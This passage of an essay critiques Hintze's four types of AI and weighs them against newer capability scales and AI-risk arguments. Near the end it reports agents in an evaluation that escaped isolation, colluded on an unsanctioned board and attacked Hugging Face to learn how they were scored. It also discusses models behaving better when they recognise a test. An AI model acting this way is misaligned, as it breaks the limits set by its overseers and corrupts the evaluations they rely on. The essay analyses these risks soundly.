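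This is a modest kind of self-representation. "I know that I may not know what is in the bag" has the same structure as Hintze's "I know I want that item". A model can make this judgment correctly without having any experiences.

### ChatGPT's verdict on itself

Hintze returned to machine consciousness after ChatGPT appeared. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and ChatGPT consistently avoided passing it. In *ChatGPT believes it is conscious*, Hintze (2023) got around this by asking ChatGPT to apply the test to itself, and it concluded that it had passed. Hintze ends by considering whether there are distinct types of consciousness, and whether the test works only between consciousnesses of the same kind.

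The title overstates what the experiment showed. The Turing test assesses conversation, so even an impartial judge's verdict would not establish consciousness. In this experiment, ChatGPT was both judge and candidate. The result also depended on how Hintze worded the request.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The statement must refer to the machine that produces it, and the reported state must be one of the statement's causes. A thermometer's reading is evidence of a room's temperature because that temperature causes the reading. If a model outputs "I am conscious" because its training text includes many such statements by people, the output is evidence about that text rather than about whether the model is conscious.

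Šekrst traced where such statements come from in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, using 66 saved versions from early training and about 90,000 generated texts. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text the models learned from first, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used later to turn a model into an assistant. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, the finished models largely went back to their earlier behaviour. No model met both conditions, and Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

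The largest of these models has 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the details may not carry over to much bigger systems. Other work supports the general conclusion. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered the question "Are you conscious?" with a plain no. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, attributes this answer to training and considers such reports unreliable, whether they affirm or deny consciousness.

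One way around the problem may be to question a model before it learns how people talk about consciousness. *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, a Scientific American opinion article by the director of the Center for the Future Mind, proposes such a test. If the model then claimed to have experiences, that would be harder to dismiss as imitation. But it would be difficult to build a fluent language model without exposing it to such talk, because people describe their inner lives in almost every kind of writing.

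### The order of Types III and IV

Hintze places theory of mind before self-awareness, although his example of the honking driver suggests the reverse order. Experiments on language models now offer some evidence about which comes first.

For knowledge, Ackerman's results favour the order of the types over the example. Models that could tell, without written reasoning, when a teammate didn't know something failed to notice when they didn't know something themselves. Children may develop in a similar order. Ackerman cites research in which only children over five could recognise their own lack of knowledge in a comparable task, and suggests that this ability develops later than the rest of theory of mind.

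It is less clear that one ability is an extension of the other. If it were, models that scored higher on tracking a teammate's knowledge should also have scored higher on tracking their own. Ackerman found no correlation between the self-knowledge task and any other among models without written reasoning. This is weak evidence, though, because almost all of these models scored close to chance on the self-knowledge task, so their scores varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

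The game also does not directly test the honking example, which involves anger rather than missing information. People may use their own feelings to understand what others feel, but work out what others know from what those people have seen.

Self-representation can also exist without theory of mind, as in a phone that reports its battery level. If Type IV instead means phenomenal consciousness, there is even less reason to place it after theory of mind. Schwitzgebel writes that there is presumably something it is like to be a bat, though people can dispute this, and a bat could have experiences without understanding what other bats believe.

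## Whether the scheme helps in judging AI progress and risk

Hardly anyone has criticised the four types by name, and there seems to be no sustained critique of Hintze's essay. Danielsson and Uthemann and Lenovo express reservations, but only in passing while using the scheme themselves. The other objections to it come from general arguments about how to measure or rank intelligence, which were aimed at other targets.

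### The types as a measure of progress

The most advanced existing machine in Hintze's 2016 essay was the self-driving car, an example of limited memory. Ten years later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Also in 2026, Friedrich puts "today's LLMs and self-driving cars" together under limited memory, so the scheme shows no progress in AI over that decade.

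Applying Hintze's definitions strictly helps only a little. Agents that keep records between tasks go beyond Type II, but only into the gap he left unnamed, and much of what improved in those ten years had little to do with memory. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models against a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual research term for general AI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, although both count as limited memory.

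The scheme also seems to place AI on a single scale with a human-like mind at the top. Hintze's text, in Robohub's reprint, calls self-awareness "the final step of AI development". Retellings encourage the same reading. Coursera's *4 Types of AI*, for example, calls self-awareness the "grand finale for the evolution of AI".

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that it is a fallacy to treat narrow and general intelligence as one continuum, on which any impressive result is a step towards general AI. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

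Mitchell's examples include Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of a revolution, and the language model GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue's specialised chess hardware did not lead to general AI. The description of GPT-3 now looks fair, because later models built on the same approach can write software and prove theorems. Only some narrow successes lead to broader abilities, and a system's type does not help predict which ones will.

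Mitchell's warning about names applies more directly to Types III and IV. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the label. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. The names "theory of mind" and "self-awareness" could mislead readers in the same way. Few readers would have taken Kismet's skill for an understanding of other minds if BetaNews had called it "G0034".

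Psychologists had a similar dispute about animals. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the habit of ranking living species on one scale, which goes back to Aristotle. Russ Dewey, in an online introduction to psychology, explains that the order rat, cat, monkey, human wrongly suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat. Cats did not descend from rats, and all these species have evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression.

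This argument only partly carries over to AI. Some systems do form a lineage, and it makes sense to ask how far GPT-5 improved on GPT-4. But engineers did not build self-driving cars by adding memory to Deep Blue. Hintze evolves artificial brains, so he has particular reason to expect development to branch rather than follow a single sequence.

Some psychologists still defend levels, including Gary Greenberg, who argues in a reply to Campbell and Hodos for a modified scale based on increasing complexity. A defender of the four types could likewise say that representing someone's beliefs is more complex than tracking a passing car. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that machines must acquire these abilities in Hintze's order, or that a human-like mind comes at the end. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) argues that human intelligence is only one of many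 possible kinds of general intelligence. An AI system could be excellent at navigation and calculation but poor at dealing with people.

The best defense of Hintze's scheme is that he was setting out a research agenda about representation, which need not distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5. The essay has held up rather well on that subject. Hintze thought the important divide might lie between machines that keep their experiences and machines that don't, and nine years later *A Definition of AGI* named long-term memory storage as a critical weakness of AI systems. This defense is weaker for the retellings, which present the types as stages of progress.

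### Scales built for measurement

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed a scale specifically to track progress. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people), generality (how many tasks it can do) and autonomy (how much it does without human control). They combine the first two in a grid:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
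|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
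| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A model that outperforms 99% of skilled programmers, but only 40% of skilled adults at most other work, would be at level 1, because level 2 requires the 50th percentile. The grid's examples of general systems are well out of date, but later models can be placed in it.

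The grid also shows that a system's type is a poor guide to its performance. The grid puts Stockfish, a chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead much as Deep Blue did, at the highest level, so a Type I machine can be superhuman at its task.

Autonomy has its own six levels, from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent acting entirely by itself. Greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. A company could build a very capable system and use it only as a consultant.

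Morris and colleagues' framework also has gaps. It proposes no benchmark and does not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues have only two, narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a leading AI laboratory wrote the framework and that there is no formal procedure for revising its levels.

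The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a different approach in its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025. These rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine separate scales, where level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings as of November 2024:

| Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Language | Social interaction |
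| Creativity | Problem solving |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Vision | Manipulation of objects |
| | Robotic intelligence |

Three of these scales cover much of Hintze's subject matter. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory corresponds roughly to his first two types and the gap between them and Type III. Social interaction corresponds roughly to Type III, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) to the part of Type IV that does not involve subjective experience. The OECD rates the scales separately, so a system can improve on one without first progressing through the others.

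Even on a single scale, systems at the same level can have different strengths. The OECD puts both GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

The OECD also states flatly that "AI lacks theory of mind". Given GPT-4's test results, this was too strong even in 2024.

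The OECD's scales also have a resolution problem, since all nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD attributes this to the scales' design, which puts what AI has already achieved at the lower levels and what remains at the upper ones. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, it also acknowledges that many abilities have no formal tests, so it relies on expert judgement for those.

Google DeepMind's later framework is more precise in principle. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They propose giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, and recording the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. Each system would get a profile, such as beating 95% of people on memory and 30% on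 social cognition, so nobody would have to decide which type it had reached.

But good tests are hardest to find for the abilities that interested Hintze most. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in existing tests of learning, metacognition and social cognition. Mitchell argues in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. The newer scales are a better guide to progress than the four types, but some of what they cover cannot yet be measured reliably.

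### The White House forecast after ten years

Hintze welcomed a White House forecast that machines were very unlikely to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years, a period that ends in 2036. The forecast was not unusually cautious for its time. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2060.

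By late 2026, several prominent forecasters expected it much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, Digg reported that month. These forecasts could be wrong. Mitchell recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years. But she also lists Legg's 2008 prediction that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which may turn out to be only a few years early.

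The White House forecast already looks much less reliable than it did in 2016. The four types would have been little help in anticipating this, because they do not measure how broad a system's abilities are. An AI system could match people at nearly all intellectual work while business guides still classified it as limited memory.

### Danger and self-awareness

Hintze's essay doesn't claim that dangerous AI is purely theoretical, and there are good reasons to reject that claim. But a reader could easily infer it by combining two other sources. IBM's merged version of the scheme puts self-awareness at the level of super AI, and Friedrich describes self-aware AI as "purely theoretical".

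In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell asks readers to imagine a program that will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the program will also be conscious doesn't change the prediction. Russell thinks the danger comes from a machine's competence in pursuing its objectives, whether or not it experiences anything.

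Russell's example assumes we already know what the program will do, so it leaves open whether consciousness could make some behaviour more likely, for instance by giving a machine a reason to avoid suffering. But it does show that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, so danger can arise before Type IV.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

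METR could describe the attack and its apparent motive without deciding whether the agents were conscious. To judge the danger, it was more useful to know what the agents could do, what they were trying to achieve and how well their developer had contained them. The autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues at least covers how much a system does without human control, which Hintze's four types leave out.

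*An AI Learning Hierarchy*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, ranks machines by their power to learn and warns that they could subjugate people well before reaching the highest level.

Hintze's own fears about AI had little to do with self-awareness. He discusses four of them in a 2017 essay, which Scientific American reprinted as *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*.

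The first risk Hintze discusses is unforeseen failure. Engineers build complex systems from many parts that they understand separately but not in combination, and small faults can add up to a catastrophe, as with the Titanic and Chernobyl. When AlphaGo makes a mistake, it only loses a game. But as AI improves, people will give it more responsibility, and the same kind of mistake will do more harm. This can happen with any of the four types; a reactive machine in charge of a power grid, for example, could black out a city.

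The next two fears concern people. One is misuse, which Hintze treats as a moral question that his research method cannot solve. The other is that society has not decided what it wants from AI, so automation could take people's jobs and enrich only the owners of the machines.

Only Hintze's last fear is about superintelligence, which might see no reason to keep humans around. Even that argument is about machines surpassing human intelligence and doesn't involve consciousness. He thought people had 50 to 250 years to prepare, far longer than forecasters in late 2026 expected.

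Hintze was less worried about unforeseen failures in his own work, because evolution in simulation would expose and remove errors before a machine entered the real world. He also suggested rewarding simulated creatures for kindness and honesty. The Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in this plan. Machines selected for their scores may learn to pursue the score itself, and a machine that only appears honest would do just as well in the simulation as an honest one.

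### Where the types do bear on risk

The order of the types is a poor guide to danger, but the abilities they describe still matter. Theory of mind matters for manipulation because knowing what people believe and what would change their minds makes it easier to deceive them reliably. The same ability also has good uses, and Morris and colleagues consider accurate models of users necessary for AI that acts as people intend. Manipulation does not require theory of mind, however, since a recommendation system could learn which videos keep people watching without representing anyone's beliefs.

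Self-representation matters for safety testing because a model that can represent its own situation may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The results would then reassure its developer but be a poor guide to its behaviour after release. This is a practical concern, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently took an interest in how their evaluation worked. Self-representation can also make a model safer, because a system that recognises the limits of its own knowledge can ask a person for help.

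Phenomenal consciousness matters for the welfare of AI systems. If a machine can suffer, people may wrong it by the way they train or use it, even if it is harmless and not very capable. Russell's argument concerns only what machines might do to people, so it doesn't make the question of machine consciousness less important for their welfare.
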